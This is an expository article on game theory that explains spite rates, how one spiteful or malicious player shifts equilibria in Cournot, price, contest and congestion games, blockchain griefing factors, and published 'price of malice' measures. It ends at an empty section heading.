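# Spiteful and malicious players in games: what they do to equilibria, to the others' payoffs and to welfare

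## What is a spiteful player?

A spiteful player gains when other players lose, and may give up some of her own payoff to make them lose. Standard models assume that each player cares only about their own payoff, but people often behave altruistically and sometimes spitefully, as Fasoulakis, Bakopoulos and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Altruism and Spite in Bimatrix Games*. Economists have used spite to explain why bidders in auctions pay more than standard models predict. Computer scientists have added malicious users to models of networks to work out how much harm a few of them can do to everyone else. Designers of blockchains (shared ledgers that many independent computers maintain for pay) use a related idea to estimate what attacks cost.

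### Games and equilibria

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a rule that gives every player a payoff for every combination of strategies. For example, two colleagues, Ruth and Carl, decide separately whether to spend their week on a joint project or work alone. Working alone earns 3 whatever the other does. Joining the project earns 4 if the other also joins and 0 otherwise. Ruth's payoff comes first in each cell below.

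| | Carl joins | Carl works alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth joins** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ruth works alone** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. If Carl joins, Ruth's best response is to join (4 against 3). If he works alone, so should she (3 against 0). A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which everyone plays a best response to everyone else. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) has the usual formal version: the combination s* is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ,

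pᵢ(s*ᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) ≥ pᵢ(sᵢ, s*₋ᵢ),

where pᵢ is player i's payoff and the subscript −i stands for everyone except i.

The project game has two equilibria in pure strategies, where players make definite choices: both join, or both work alone. It also has one in mixed strategies, where players choose by lottery. In that equilibrium, each joins with probability 3/4. Joining then earns 4 × 3/4 = 3 on average, the same as working alone, so neither can gain by changing the odds.

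Total welfare is the sum of the payoffs. It is 8 when both join, 6 when both work alone, and 6 on average in the mixed equilibrium. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the best possible total to the total at the worst Nash equilibrium, here 8/6, or about 1.33. The price of stability is the same ratio taken at the best equilibrium, here 8/8 = 1. When the numbers are costs, as in *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs* (2023), the price of anarchy has the worst equilibrium's cost on top. *Correlated Anarchy in Overlapping Wireless Networks* (2008) calls the two measures the "pessimistic" and "optimistic" price of anarchy. Ruth and Carl can lose two units of welfare without any ill will, if each expects the other not to join.

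### Two formulas for one preference

The numbers in the table are material payoffs: what the game itself gives each player, before any feelings about what the others get. A selfish player maximises her material payoff. A spiteful player maximises

U = (her own material payoff) − θ × (the sum of the others' material payoffs).

The number θ (theta) is a player's spite rate, the most she would give up to take one unit away from the others. At θ = 0 she is selfish, and a negative θ would make her an altruist. Suppose Ruth is spiteful and Carl joins the project. Joining gives her a utility of 4 − 4θ, and working alone gives her 3 − 0 = 3, so she works alone when θ exceeds 1/4.

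The formula determines how a spiteful player acts but doesn't change the game's rules for what she earns. Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003) make this explicit in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, where bidders' dislike of a rival's gain affects their bids, but money changes hands as in any auction. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, also separates "material" payoffs from the "modified" payoffs that players pursue, and studies whether the material payoffs rise or fall.

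A second formula is at least as common. Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham (2007), in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, have bidders maximise a weighted average of their own profit and their competitors' losses. *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* has the two-player case in symbols, with a spite coefficient α between 0 and 1. For any number of players it becomes

V = (1 − α) × (own payoff) − α × (sum of the others' payoffs).

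As long as α is below 1, dividing V by the positive number 1 − α gives

V/(1 − α) = (own payoff) − [α/(1 − α)] × (sum of the others' payoffs).

Dividing a utility by a positive constant does not change how a player ranks outcomes or lotteries over outcomes, so it does not change best responses or equilibria. The two formulas therefore describe the same preference, with θ = α/(1 − α) and α = θ/(1 + θ). For example, α values of 0.1, 1/2 and 0.9 correspond to spite rates of 1/9, 1 and 9.

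The same letter can mean different things in different papers, so it helps to check which formula a paper uses. Morgan and colleagues also write α, but they use it in the first formula, in place of θ. Their α = 1 describes a bidder who would pay a dollar to cost her rival a dollar, whereas α = 1 in the second formula describes a player who does not care about her own money at all. Milchtaich puts weight 1 − r on a player's own payoff and r on the whole group's total, which includes her own payoff. This simplifies to (own payoff) + r × (the others' payoffs), so θ = −r.

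Both formulas are simplifications. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, points out that such a coefficient depends on the units and makes sense only if everyone's payoffs are on a comparable scale. He defends the linear form as an approximation for the small sums used in laboratory experiments, but calls it unsuitable for large stakes. The formulas also count a loss of ten units for one person the same as a loss of one unit for each of ten people.

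### From free harm to pure malice

Spite rates lie on a line that starts at zero and has no upper end.

A player who harms others only when doing so does not lower her own payoff comes just above zero. In *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025) study agents who maximise their own payoff first and use harm to others only to choose between options that give them the same payoff. In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, a losing bidder of this type who knew the winning bid would raise her own to just below it. She would still pay nothing, and the winner would pay more. A very small θ gives nearly the same preference, but a player with any positive θ accepts a small loss if the harm is large enough. The paper's definition also requires that a spiteful move that leaves the player's own payoff unchanged make no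 other player better off, whereas the θ formula offsets one player's loss with another's gain.

Further along, at finite θ, the player is willing to give up some of her own payoff to harm others. In a two-player game, θ = 1 means that she cares only about the gap between her payoff and the other's. Levine assumes that nobody puts as much weight, positive or negative, on an opponent's payoff as on his own, so he keeps θ below 1.

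As θ grows without limit, she becomes purely malicious and wants only to minimise what the others get. *Congestion Games with Malicious Players* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou, 2008) studies this case and defines a malicious player's utility as minus the sum of the other players' utilities. With any finite θ, however large, she still prefers more money to less when the harm is equal, but at α = 1 she does not.

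### The spite rate and the damage ratio

The spite rate describes a person. Whether she actually harms anyone depends also on how much harm a given sacrifice buys, and that is a fact about the game. Suppose an action costs her c and costs the others D in total. Her utility changes by −c + θD, which is positive exactly when

θ × (D/c) > 1.

The fraction D/c is the damage ratio. When Ruth walks out on Carl, she loses 1 and he loses 4. The ratio is therefore 4, which is why her threshold was 1/4.

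Papers on blockchains call the damage ratio the "griefing factor", after the video-game slang for spoiling other people's play. Buterin (2018), in *Discouragement Attacks*, defines a factor of N as the ability to make others lose $N by giving up $1. George (2023), in *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors*, describes each player by a threshold λ, the lowest factor at which she is willing to do harm, which corresponds to a spite rate of θ = 1/λ. In his introductory example, a player gives up $1 to keep $2 from her opponent, which anyone with a spite rate above 1/2 would do.

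Buterin's calculations show that the ratio can vary widely within a single system. The players are validators, who deposit coins and earn rewards for signing messages that keep the blockchain running. In one of his reward schemes, everyone's reward shrinks in proportion to the share of validators whose signatures are missing. An attacker who controls half the validators can block the signatures of a few others. The victims lose their whole reward, everyone else, including the attacker, loses a little, and the damage ratio is close to 3. If the attacker blocks nearly all the others, the ratio falls to 2. A small minority can do harm only by going offline and giving up its own rewards, and its ratio is at most 1. So a player with θ = 0.4 would block a few signatures if she held half the system (0.4 × 3 = 1.2), but would not block them all (0.4 × 2 = 0.8), and would not attack as a small validator.

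George finds the measure appealing because a designer can calculate these ratios from the payoffs alone, without knowing the attacker's motives. He restricts it to actions that lower the attacker's own payoff. The restriction makes sense because when an action benefits both players, both "losses" are negative, and dividing one by the other gives a positive number, just as it does when both players are harmed. Buterin instead assigns an infinite factor to harm that doesn't lower the attacker's payoff.

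In a constant-sum game, the payoffs always add up to the same number. A player therefore can't hurt the others as a group by sacrificing payoff, because they gain whatever the player gives up. George proves that the equilibria of these games are the same at every level of spite.

### Byzantine players, saboteurs and bidders with real losses

Three other figures in the literature look like the spiteful player from outside.

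A Byzantine player may do anything. The term comes from distributed computing, where engineers want a system to survive components that fail in arbitrary ways. Babaioff and colleagues contrast their own model with that of Eliaz (2002), who designs rules meant to work even if up to k players are "faulty" and follow any strategy, with nobody knowing who or how many they are. A spiteful player is more predictable because she has an aim. The term is not used consistently, however. In *When Selfish Meets Evil*, Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006) call their harmful players Byzantine but make them purely malicious, with the objective of making the selfish players' total cost as high as possible regardless of their own cost. They leave the malicious players' own costs out of social welfare, since otherwise such a player could lower welfare simply by hurting herself, and their "price of malice"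 therefore leaves those costs out too. They also observe that Byzantine players do not respond to rules or financial incentives. A player with a finite spite rate does respond, and stops doing harm if a designer lowers the damage ratio below 1/θ.

A selfish saboteur harms others because doing so raises the saboteur's own payoff. In Buterin's "discouragement attack", for example, an attacker with just over half the validators ignores everyone else's messages. The others earn nothing and leave, and the attacker's income rises from about half of a fixed pot to all of it. A purely selfish player (θ = 0) would do this. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* defines spite as valuing reductions in others' fitness intrinsically. A spiteful player therefore still cares what happens to the others when their own material payoff is held fixed, while a selfish saboteur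 does not.

Whether a player counts as spiteful or selfish depends on where the modeller ends the game. Sharma and Sandholm (2010), in *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions*, name two sources of spite, one psychological and one strategic. In the strategic case, a firm that makes a competitor overpay today may face a weaker competitor tomorrow. That firm is spiteful in a model of the auction alone and selfish in a model that includes the following years. Brandt and colleagues, like Morgan and colleagues, accept both explanations, and which one is right makes little difference when predicting bids. It matters for welfare, because future profits are material payoffs and belong in the total, while a taste for others' losses does not.

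The last type is the bidder who suffers a material loss when a rival wins, say because the rival will use the patent on sale to take her customers. Economists call this loss a negative externality, and it counts towards welfare because it is material. Morgan and colleagues note a further difference when they compare their model with one by Das Varma (2002), where a losing bidder may suffer a fixed loss that depends on who wins. A fixed loss gives her a reason to keep the rival from winning but no reason to make him pay more if he does win, whereas a spiteful bidder benefits from every extra dollar the rival pays.

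### Is she irrational?

Babaioff and colleagues begin with the familiar complaint that game theory studies rational agents while much of what people do looks irrational. The standard answer, they write, is that "irrational" agents are rational players with very strange utility functions. The spiteful player fits that answer well, because her preference is consistent and can be written as a one-line formula. Levine similarly says that once players' feelings about each other are part of their utilities, his model is an ordinary game and needs no new theorems.

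Babaioff and colleagues accept the answer for the class of all games that can be written as a payoff table. They object that much of the field studies particular classes, such as auctions and congestion games, in which players choose routes that slow down as more people use them. Researchers hope to apply results about these classes to real markets and networks, but the results rely on payoffs of a special form. In a congestion game, for example, a driver minds only the delay on his own route. A spiteful player's utility doesn't have that form, so methods that work for selfish players can fail. According to *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017), a strategy that is dominated in the ordinary game, meaning that some alternative does better whatever the others choose, need not stay dominated once players care about each other's payoffs. A congestion game with only selfish drivers always has a pure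 Nash equilibrium, but Babaioff and colleagues show that it may have none when one malicious player controls part of the traffic.

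## What happens to the equilibrium when one player turns spiteful?

When a player turns spiteful, she changes her behaviour and the others adjust to it. Their adjustment can matter more than her spiteful act, and sometimes she earns more as a result than she did as a selfish player. This can happen with just two competing firms.

### Two firms, one of them spiteful

In a Cournot competition, two firms with no costs sell the same product. They choose quantities q1 and q2, and the market price is then 120 − q1 − q2. Firm 1 is selfish and firm 2 has spite rate θ.

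Firm 1 maximises its profit, q1(120 − q1 − q2). Setting the derivative with respect to q1 to zero gives 120 − 2q1 − q2 = 0, or

q1 = 60 − q2/2.

Firm 2 maximises its own profit minus θ times firm 1's, which is (q2 − θq1)(120 − q1 − q2). The same step gives 120 − 2q2 − (1 − θ)q1 = 0, or

q2 = 60 − (1 − θ)q1/2.

Each equation is a reaction curve: it gives one firm's best output for every output of the other. The equilibrium lies where the curves cross. Firm 1's equation can be rewritten as q2 = 120 − 2q1, and putting this into firm 2's equation leaves (3 + θ)q1 = 120. Hence

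q1 = 120/(3 + θ) and q2 = 120(1 + θ)/(3 + θ).

The price is 120/(3 + θ), so firm 1 earns 14400/(3 + θ)² and firm 2 earns 14400(1 + θ)/(3 + θ)². In the table, consumer surplus is the value buyers get beyond what they pay, which here is half the square of total output. Total surplus is consumer surplus plus the two profits.

| θ | q1 | q2 | Price | Profit 1 | Profit 2 | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
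|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1600 | 1600 | 3200 | 6400 |
| 1 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 900 | 1800 | 4050 | 6750 |
| 3 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 400 | 1600 | 5000 | 7000 |
| 9 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 1000 | 6050 | 7150 |
| no limit | 0 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7200 | 7200 |

Firm 1's profit falls as Firm 2 becomes more spiteful. For any θ between 0 and 3, Firm 2 earns more than it would if it were selfish, and it earns the most at θ = 1.

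At θ = 0, both firms produce 40. At θ = 1, firm 2 wants to produce 60 whatever firm 1 does. If firm 1 stayed at 40, the price would fall to 20, and firm 2 would earn 1200 and firm 1 would earn 800. Firm 2 would have given up 400 to reduce its rival's profit by 800, a damage ratio of 2. But firm 1's best output is now 30. Cutting back to 30 brings the price up to 30 and raises firm 1's profit by only 100, to 900, while firm 2's profit rises by 600, to 1800.

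Firm 2's profit peaks at θ = 1 because it then produces as much as a Stackelberg leader, the firm that moves first. If firm 2 could announce its output in advance and firm 1 replied along its reaction curve, firm 2 would earn q2(60 − q2/2), which is highest at q2 = 60. A spite rate of 1 leads firm 2 to the same output without an announcement, provided firm 1 expects it. At higher rates firm 2 produces more than 60 and its profit falls, and beyond θ = 3 it earns less than it would without spite.

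Buyers gain throughout, because the spiteful firm hurts its rival by selling more. The firms' combined profit falls from 3200 to 2700 at θ = 1 and to 2000 at θ = 3, and in both cases consumer surplus rises by more than profit falls.

### Why the victim loses and the spiteful player may not

The same reasoning works for any two-player game in which the actions vary smoothly. The victim chooses x and earns u(x, y). The spiteful player chooses y and earns v(x, y). In equilibrium

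∂u/∂x = 0 and ∂v/∂y − θ ∂u/∂y = 0.

Five numbers, all measured at the selfish equilibrium, describe what happens when θ rises slightly from zero:

- h = ∂u/∂y, the effect on the victim of a small rise in her action;
- k = ∂v/∂x, the effect on her of a small rise in his action;
- ρ, the slope of his reaction curve, meaning how far x moves when y rises by one unit;
- σ, the slope of her reaction curve;
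- c = −∂²v/∂y², which is positive because she is at a maximum.

Write x′ and y′ for the rates at which the two actions change with θ. Differentiating the equilibrium conditions gives x′ = ρy′ and y′ = σx′ − h/c. Combining them,

y′ = −h/[c(1 − ρσ)].

In a stable equilibrium, where the players drift back after a small disturbance as each replies to the other, ρσ is below 1 and the bracket is positive. She therefore moves in whichever direction hurts him. His payoff changes at the rate

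hy′ = −h²/[c(1 − ρσ)],

which is negative whenever her action affects him at all. His own adjustment drops out because he was already at his best choice, where small changes cost him almost nothing.

For the same reason, her own change of action costs her almost nothing at first. What remains is the effect of his reaction on her:

kx′ = −hkρ/[c(1 − ρσ)].

When hk is positive, either each player's action harms the other or each player's action helps the other. The spiteful player then gains if ρ is negative, meaning that the other player lowers his action when she raises hers, and loses if ρ is positive, meaning that he raises his too. In the two-firm example, h = k = −40, ρ = σ = −1/2 and c = 2. The formulas give a loss for firm 1 of about 1067 per unit of θ and a gain for firm 2 of about 533, which match the slopes of the exact profits at θ = 0.

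At larger θ the victim's payoff keeps falling as long as the equilibrium stays stable. The spiteful player's own payoff gains a second term, θhy′, which is always negative and is the direct loss from her spite. In the example, this loss exceeds her benefit from firm 1's retreat once θ passes 1.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, build a general result on this difference between the tiny direct loss and the larger effect of the rival's reaction. They show that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of distortion in a player's aims, some degree of the distortion raises her actual payoff. The useful distortion may be altruism instead of spite, since a little altruism helps her where a little spite hurts, and vice versa. Their main results assume that the rival can see her preferences. In the two-firm example, if firm 1 didn't know about the spite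 and stayed at 40, firm 2 would earn 1200 instead of 1800.

### Competing on price, or for a prize

Firms that compete on price react the other way. Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products at no cost, and each sells 120 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price). If both firms are selfish, both prices are 40 and each firm earns 3200. Firm 1's reaction curve is p1 = 30 + p2/4, which slopes upwards, so firm 1 cuts its price when firm 2 does. With spite rate θ, firm 2 sets p2 = 30 + (1 − θ)p1/4. At θ = 1, firm 2 charges 30 and firm 1 charges 37.5. Firm 1 then earns 2812.5 and firm 2 earns 2925, so both earn less than when firm 2 is selfish. Firm 1's price cut lowers firm 2's profit by 75, whereas its output cut in the quantity game raised firm 2's profit by 600.

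The spiteful firm still earns more than its rival here, 2925 against 2812.5. Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1999), in *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, prove a general version of this for symmetric games. Their player cares about her own payoff and its ratio to the average payoff, which differs somewhat from the θ formula. If one such player faces selfish opponents, and best replies rise with the others' actions as they do in price competition, she earns more than they do in every equilibrium where she acts differently from them. With two players, if she earned less than her rival, she could copy his action and draw level, and in games of this kind the switch would also raise her own payoff, so she wasn't playing a best response. They find the same advantage in standard quantity competition. However, a player can earn more than her rival and still earn less than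 she would have as a selfish player.

A lottery contest falls exactly between the two kinds of competition. *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest* (Milchtaich and Zahojay, 2023) studies a model in which two parties spend money to win a prize worth 1, and a party that spends x against y wins with probability x/(x + y). If each unit of spending costs 1, two selfish contestants spend 1/4 each and earn 1/4 each on average. At that point, a small change in one contestant's spending doesn't change the other's best response, so ρ = 0 and slight spite has no first-order effect on the spiteful contestant's payoff. For any θ, she earns (1 + θ)/(2 + θ)² in equilibrium and her selfish opponent earns 1/(2 + θ)². At θ = 1 she earns 2/9 and he earns 1/9, so she does better than he does, but both earn less than the 1/4 they would get if both were selfish.

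### Games with only a few choices

When players have only a few options, a small amount of spite may change nothing, while slightly more may remove an equilibrium. In the project game, Ruth and Carl earn 4 each if they join together, and working alone earns 3. Both joining is still an equilibrium if Ruth's spite rate is below 1/4. Above 1/4, working alone is best for Ruth whatever Carl does, so Carl works alone too and each earns 3.

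She wanted to give up 1 to cost Carl 4, but once he adjusts, her loss of 1 costs him only 1. For spite rates θ between 1/4 and 1, she is worse off even by her own spiteful standard, because both working alone gives her a utility of 3 − 3θ, which is less than the 4 − 4θ she would get if both joined. She can't get back to both joining, because Carl knows that if he joined, she would work alone.

In the mixed equilibrium, by contrast, Ruth's spite changes only Carl's behaviour. Each player's probability of joining has to keep the other indifferent between joining and working alone. Ruth's probability depends on Carl's preferences, which haven't changed, so she still joins with probability 3/4. Carl's depends on Ruth's preferences, so he now has to join with probability 3/(4 − 4θ), which is 5/6 at θ = 0.1. Carl still earns 3 on average, and Ruth's average rises from 3 to 3.25. But this equilibrium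 is fragile, because if Carl became slightly more likely to join, Ruth would do best to join for certain.

### How far the victim can fall

When a purely malicious player faces a single victim, her utility is the negative of the victim's payoff. The game is then zero-sum, so in equilibrium the victim gets exactly his security value, the most he can guarantee himself whatever she does.

In any equilibrium against a purely malicious opponent, the victim gets exactly his security value, s. Some strategy, possibly a lottery, guarantees him s, and he is playing a best response, so he gets at least s. This lower bound holds whatever his opponent wants. He also gets at most s, because a purely malicious opponent pushes his payoff as low as it will go given his strategy, and no strategy of his has a worst case better than s.

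The first half of the argument also covers the ordinary game between selfish players, so none of its equilibria gives the victim less than s. A purely malicious opponent is therefore the worst a single victim can meet in equilibrium. Carl's security value is 3, which he can guarantee by working alone. He gets 4 or 3 in the equilibria with a selfish Ruth and exactly 3 against a purely malicious one. The security value can be very low, however. In the quantity game, firm 1 cannot guarantee itself any profit, because firm 2 can always produce 120 and drive the price to zero.

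With several victims, the malicious player minimises the sum of their payoffs, and the victims can also lower one another's payoffs, so the game is no longer zero-sum between her and any one of them. Each victim still gets at least his minmax value in equilibrium. This is the lowest payoff the others' strategies can leave him with when he plays his best reply to them. In equilibrium he is already playing a best reply to the others' strategies, so he can't get less, whatever the others want.

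A victim's minmax value is never below his security value, and with three or more players it can be higher. To hold him to his security value, the others might have to coordinate their random choices in secret, but in a Nash equilibrium they randomise independently. These lower bounds on each victim's payoff don't determine whether a group of victims does better or worse than it would in a game among selfish players, and some groups do better with a malicious player present.

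### When everyone is equally spiteful

So far one player has been spiteful and the other selfish. Milchtaich asks what happens when everyone in a group has the same degree of altruism or spite. A footnote in his *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* (2021) distinguishes spite in this sense, which is a bad social norm, from the malice of a few exceptional users.

For small θ, the formulas above already contain much of the answer. In a symmetric game where both players become slightly spiteful, each gets the benefit of her own spite and suffers from the other's. Symmetry makes h = k and ρ = σ, and the two effects add up to

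−h²/[c(1 − ρ)].

When θ is small, each firm in the quantity game gains about 533 per unit of θ from its own spite and loses about 1067 from its rival's, a net loss of about 533. If both firms have spite rate θ, each produces 120/(3 − θ) and earns 14400(1 − θ)/(3 − θ)². At θ = 1/2 each earns 1152. At θ = 1 both produce 60, the price is zero, and neither earns anything, whereas a firm with θ = 1 facing a selfish rival earns 1800.

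The expression is negative when ρ, the slope of the reaction curve, is below 1, and positive when it is above 1. Milchtaich proves a much more general version. He calls a strategy stable if, when players switch from it one by one to a nearby alternative, those who switch lose on average. For a single numerical choice, this essentially means that the reaction curve has a slope below 1. If the equilibria stay stable as the shared spite rate gradually rises, everyone's material payoff falls or stays the same. If the equilibria are "definitely unstable", meaning that those who switch gain on average, everyone's material payoff rises.

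He illustrates both cases with one pair of firms. They compete on quantity and have no production costs, as before, but face a strongly curved demand. There are two equilibria, one in which each firm produces less than 2 units and one, worse for both, in which each produces more. A little mutual spite raises the output each firm wants for any given output of its rival. At the low-output equilibrium, both firms then produce more and earn less. At the high-output equilibrium, the reaction curve is steeper than 45 degrees, so when it shifts up it meets the 45-degree line at a lower output, and both firms produce less and earn more.

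His 2012 paper also shows that mutual spite can never raise the profits of two identical firms if their total revenue is a concave function of total output, as it is in the example with price 120 − q1 − q2. The later paper extends the analysis to road-like networks in which each user can split her traffic between routes and delay grows in proportion to traffic, and shows that total payoff never rises as the shared spite rate goes from 0 to 1. The 2012 paper states its main theorem for asymmetric games with the directions reversed, and the 2021 paper states it correctly.

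Milchtaich and Zahojay reach the same conclusion for the lottery contest. If both contestants have spite rate θ, each spends (1 + θ)/4 and earns (1 − θ)/4, so at θ = 1 together they spend the whole prize. They stress that mutual spite always hurts here because of how these contests work, and that this does not hold in every game.

The project game is a small example of the paradox. If Ruth and Carl both have a spite rate of 0.1, each joins with probability 5/6 in the mixed equilibrium, and each earns about 3.28 instead of 3. They wouldn't stay at this equilibrium after a small disturbance, which may seem a reason to dismiss the result.

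That dismissal works only if real groups avoid equilibria that are unstable in Milchtaich's sense, and he shows that whether they do depends on how people adjust. In the replicator dynamics, a standard model, strategies that earn more than average become more common. He gives a variant of rock–paper–scissors whose only equilibrium attracts the population under these dynamics, although it is not stable in his sense. Mutual spite raises the players' payoffs at this equilibrium, but only slightly. His formula gives 0.069 for selfish players and 0.074 for players with a spite rate of 1/2.

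### When trade disappears

In all these examples an equilibrium with some activity survives, even if its payoffs fall, but in a small market spite can stop trade completely. Lombardi and Tonin (2018), in *On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents*, study markets in which some traders own one good and the rest own another. Each trader offers part of what she owns, and the price is the ratio of the two total offers. "No trade" is always an equilibrium, because nobody can gain by being the only one to make an offer. With selfish traders and large enough gains from trade, an equilibrium with trade also exists.

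One of their examples has two owners of each good, and the owners of good x have a spite rate of 1/2 towards the owners of good y. Every unit of x they offer benefits the owners of y, and their dislike of this outweighs what they get in return, so no trade is the only equilibrium. If the two traders on each side behave alike, total offers of x are 4.5 × (1/8 − θ/2)² for spite rates θ up to 1/4. With selfish traders (θ = 0), that is about 0.07 of a unit, out of the 8 they own, so there was little trade to lose. Offers fall to a quarter of that at θ = 1/8 and to zero at θ = 1/4.

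In another of their examples, only one of the four traders is spiteful, and her target is the other seller of the same good. Setting derivatives to zero, as above, gives exactly one solution with trade, in which she offers about 3.1 of her 4 units. But her spite makes her payoff curve convex there, so that offer gives her less utility than any nearby offer. She would change it, and again only the equilibrium without trade remains. The method finds an equilibrium only if each player's solution is a maximum, which spite can prevent.

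These are examples, and Lombardi and Tonin do not claim that spite always ends trade. They cite Dufwenberg and colleagues (2011), who found that people with this kind of concern for others behave exactly like selfish traders in perfectly competitive markets, because no single trader can move the price and so nobody can hurt anyone by holding back.

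## How should outcomes with and without the spiteful player be compared?

The price of anarchy compares an equilibrium with the best possible outcome. Measuring how much one player's spite lowers the others' payoffs requires comparing two equilibria, one in which she is spiteful and one in which she isn't. The result could be called the "price of spite", but that phrase has no settled definition. Computer scientists have defined several different measures for purely malicious players.

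### Five choices

The choices about how to compare outcomes matter in the example of the two firms that compete on quantity. When both are selfish, each earns 1600. When firm 2 has a spite rate of 1, firm 1 earns 900 and firm 2 earns 1800.

The spiteful player may replace a selfish one or join a game that previously went on without her. If firm 2 was selfish and turns spiteful, firm 1's profit falls by 700. If firm 1 was alone in the market and earned 3600, the arrival of a spiteful rival lowers its profit by 2700, but 2000 of that loss is ordinary competition that a selfish rival would also have caused. Comparing the spiteful player with a selfish one isolates the effect of her motives. Comparing the game with and without her suits questions about outsiders, such as an attacker who would otherwise have no reason to be on the network.

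The comparison also depends on whose payoffs are counted. Firm 1's profit without spite is 1600/900, or about 1.78, times its profit with spite. For the two firms' combined profit, the ratio is 3200/2700, or about 1.19. When buyers' payoffs are included, it is 6400/6750, or about 0.95, so spite raises the total.

Measures of malice usually leave out the malicious players' own payoffs, since an attacker could otherwise lower the total just by hurting herself. Moscibroda and colleagues add that the other players have no particular reason to care how attackers fare. This reason is weaker for a player with a finite spite rate. Firm 2's 1800 is real money. Leaving it out makes sense when measuring harm to others, but not when judging whether spite makes the whole group poorer.

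When a game has several equilibria, one can compare the worst equilibria with and without the spiteful player, or the best ones. In the project game, replacing a selfish Ruth with a purely malicious one does not lower Carl's payoff in the worst equilibrium, because two selfish players may already end up working alone. In the best equilibrium, it lowers his payoff by 1.

The comparison can be a ratio, a difference or a rate of change. Firm 1 earns 14400/(3 + θ)² against a rival with spite rate θ, so the ratio of its selfish-rival profit to this is

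(1 + θ/3)².

The ratio of firm 1's profit without spite to its profit with spite grows without limit as θ rises, but the difference never exceeds 1600, the profit it started with. At θ = 0 the ratio rises at a rate of 2/3, so a spite rate of 0.03 costs firm 1 about 2% of its profit. Another drawback of ratios is that they depend on what else the victim earns. If firm 1 also earned 1600 in another market, the ratio at θ = 1 would be 3200/2500 = 1.28 instead of 1.78, although the equilibrium and the loss of 700 would be the same.

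Finally, the outcomes with and without the spiteful player may come from the same game, or each may come from the worst game in some class. All the numbers above come from one game, while several published measures take each outcome from the worst game in a class.

For a single spiteful player in a known game, the most informative convention is to replace a selfish player with the spiteful one, count only the others' payoffs, state the spite rate, and report the worst and best equilibria separately. The expression (1 + θ/3)² is a price of spite in this sense. The firms have only one equilibrium, so it is both the worst and the best.

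### The published measures

Moscibroda and colleagues introduced the "price of malice" in 2006, for a game in which the owners of n computers decide whether to install anti-virus software. Of the n players, b are malicious. For each instance I of the game, they take the selfish players' total cost at the worst equilibrium and divide it by the lowest total cost that n cooperating players could reach. The largest such ratio is the price of Byzantine anarchy:

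PoB(b) = max over I of [worst equilibrium cost of I with b malicious players / optimal cost of I].

With no malicious players this is the ordinary price of anarchy. The price of malice is then

PoM(b) = PoB(b)/PoB(0).

A PoM(b) of 2 means that b malicious players double the factor by which the worst equilibrium can exceed the optimum. PoM(b) can also be below 1, in which case the paper uses its inverse, 1/PoM(b), and calls it the "Fear Factor".

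Under this definition, only the selfish players have to play best responses in equilibrium, while the malicious ones follow a fixed plan of attack. The cost in the numerator is a total over the n − b selfish players, but the optimum is a total over all n. If 10 of 100 players with equal costs turned malicious and the other 90 fared exactly as before, the numerator would fall by a tenth, although nobody would be better off. This distortion is negligible when b is small compared with n.

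Babaioff and colleagues avoid it by using the average delay of the ordinary traffic. Their setting is a network with total traffic v, made up of drivers so small that no single one affects the delays. D(G) is the average delay in network G without malice, and D(G, εv) is the ordinary drivers' average delay at the worst equilibrium once a malicious player controls a share ε of the traffic. Their price of malice is

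PoM(G) = lim (as ε → 0) of [D(G, εv) − D(G)] / [ε × D(G)].

If this price is 3 and 1% of the traffic is malicious, delays rise by roughly 3%. A negative price is called a "windfall of malice". On a single road the price is zero, because the malicious traffic replaces ordinary traffic and slows the others no more than that traffic did. The price can be positive only if the malicious player has a more harmful route to take. The limit captures only the first-order effect, so it leaves out harm that grows with the square of ε.

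Gairing (2008), in *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games*, returned to games with a finite number of players and added uncertainty. Player u is malicious with a known probability pᵤ, and the others can't tell whether she is. The expected number of malicious players is Δ, the sum of these probabilities. If cᵤ is the delay that player u expects when she is selfish, the social cost is

SC = [sum of (1 − pᵤ) × cᵤ] / (n − Δ),

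which is the average delay of the selfish players, weighted by how likely each is to be selfish. His price of Byzantine anarchy, PoB(Δ), is the largest ratio of this cost to the malice-free optimum, over all games with the given Δ and all their equilibria. His price of malice is again PoB(Δ)/PoB(0). For windfalls, however, he uses a single game and divides its worst equilibrium cost without malice by its worst equilibrium cost with malice. Malice helps when this ratio is above 1.

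In all three measures the players who aren't malicious are selfish. Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan (2009), in *The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games*, ask instead how malice affects a well-run system. A planner routes a share 1 − α of the traffic to keep that share's total cost low, and an opponent routes the rest to make that cost high. They divide the planner's equilibrium cost by (1 − α) times the optimal cost for all the traffic. They call the result the "cost of malice" because two other measures were already called the "price of malice".

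| Measure | Who is malicious | What it compares | Which games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of malice, Moscibroda and colleagues | b of n players | Selfish players' total cost, relative to the optimum | Worst game on each side |
| Price of malice, Babaioff and colleagues | A vanishing share of traffic | Average delay of ordinary traffic, as a rate of change | One game |
| Price of malice, Gairing | Each player, with some probability | Selfish players' average cost, relative to the optimum | Worst game on each side |
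| Windfall of malice, Gairing | Each player, with some probability | Selfish players' average cost | One game |
| Cost of malice, Chakrabarty and colleagues | A share α of traffic | Planner's cost, relative to its share of the optimum | One game |

All five use replacement, leave out the malicious players' own costs and look at the worst equilibrium. None uses a finite spite rate.

### A game where malice helps and hurts

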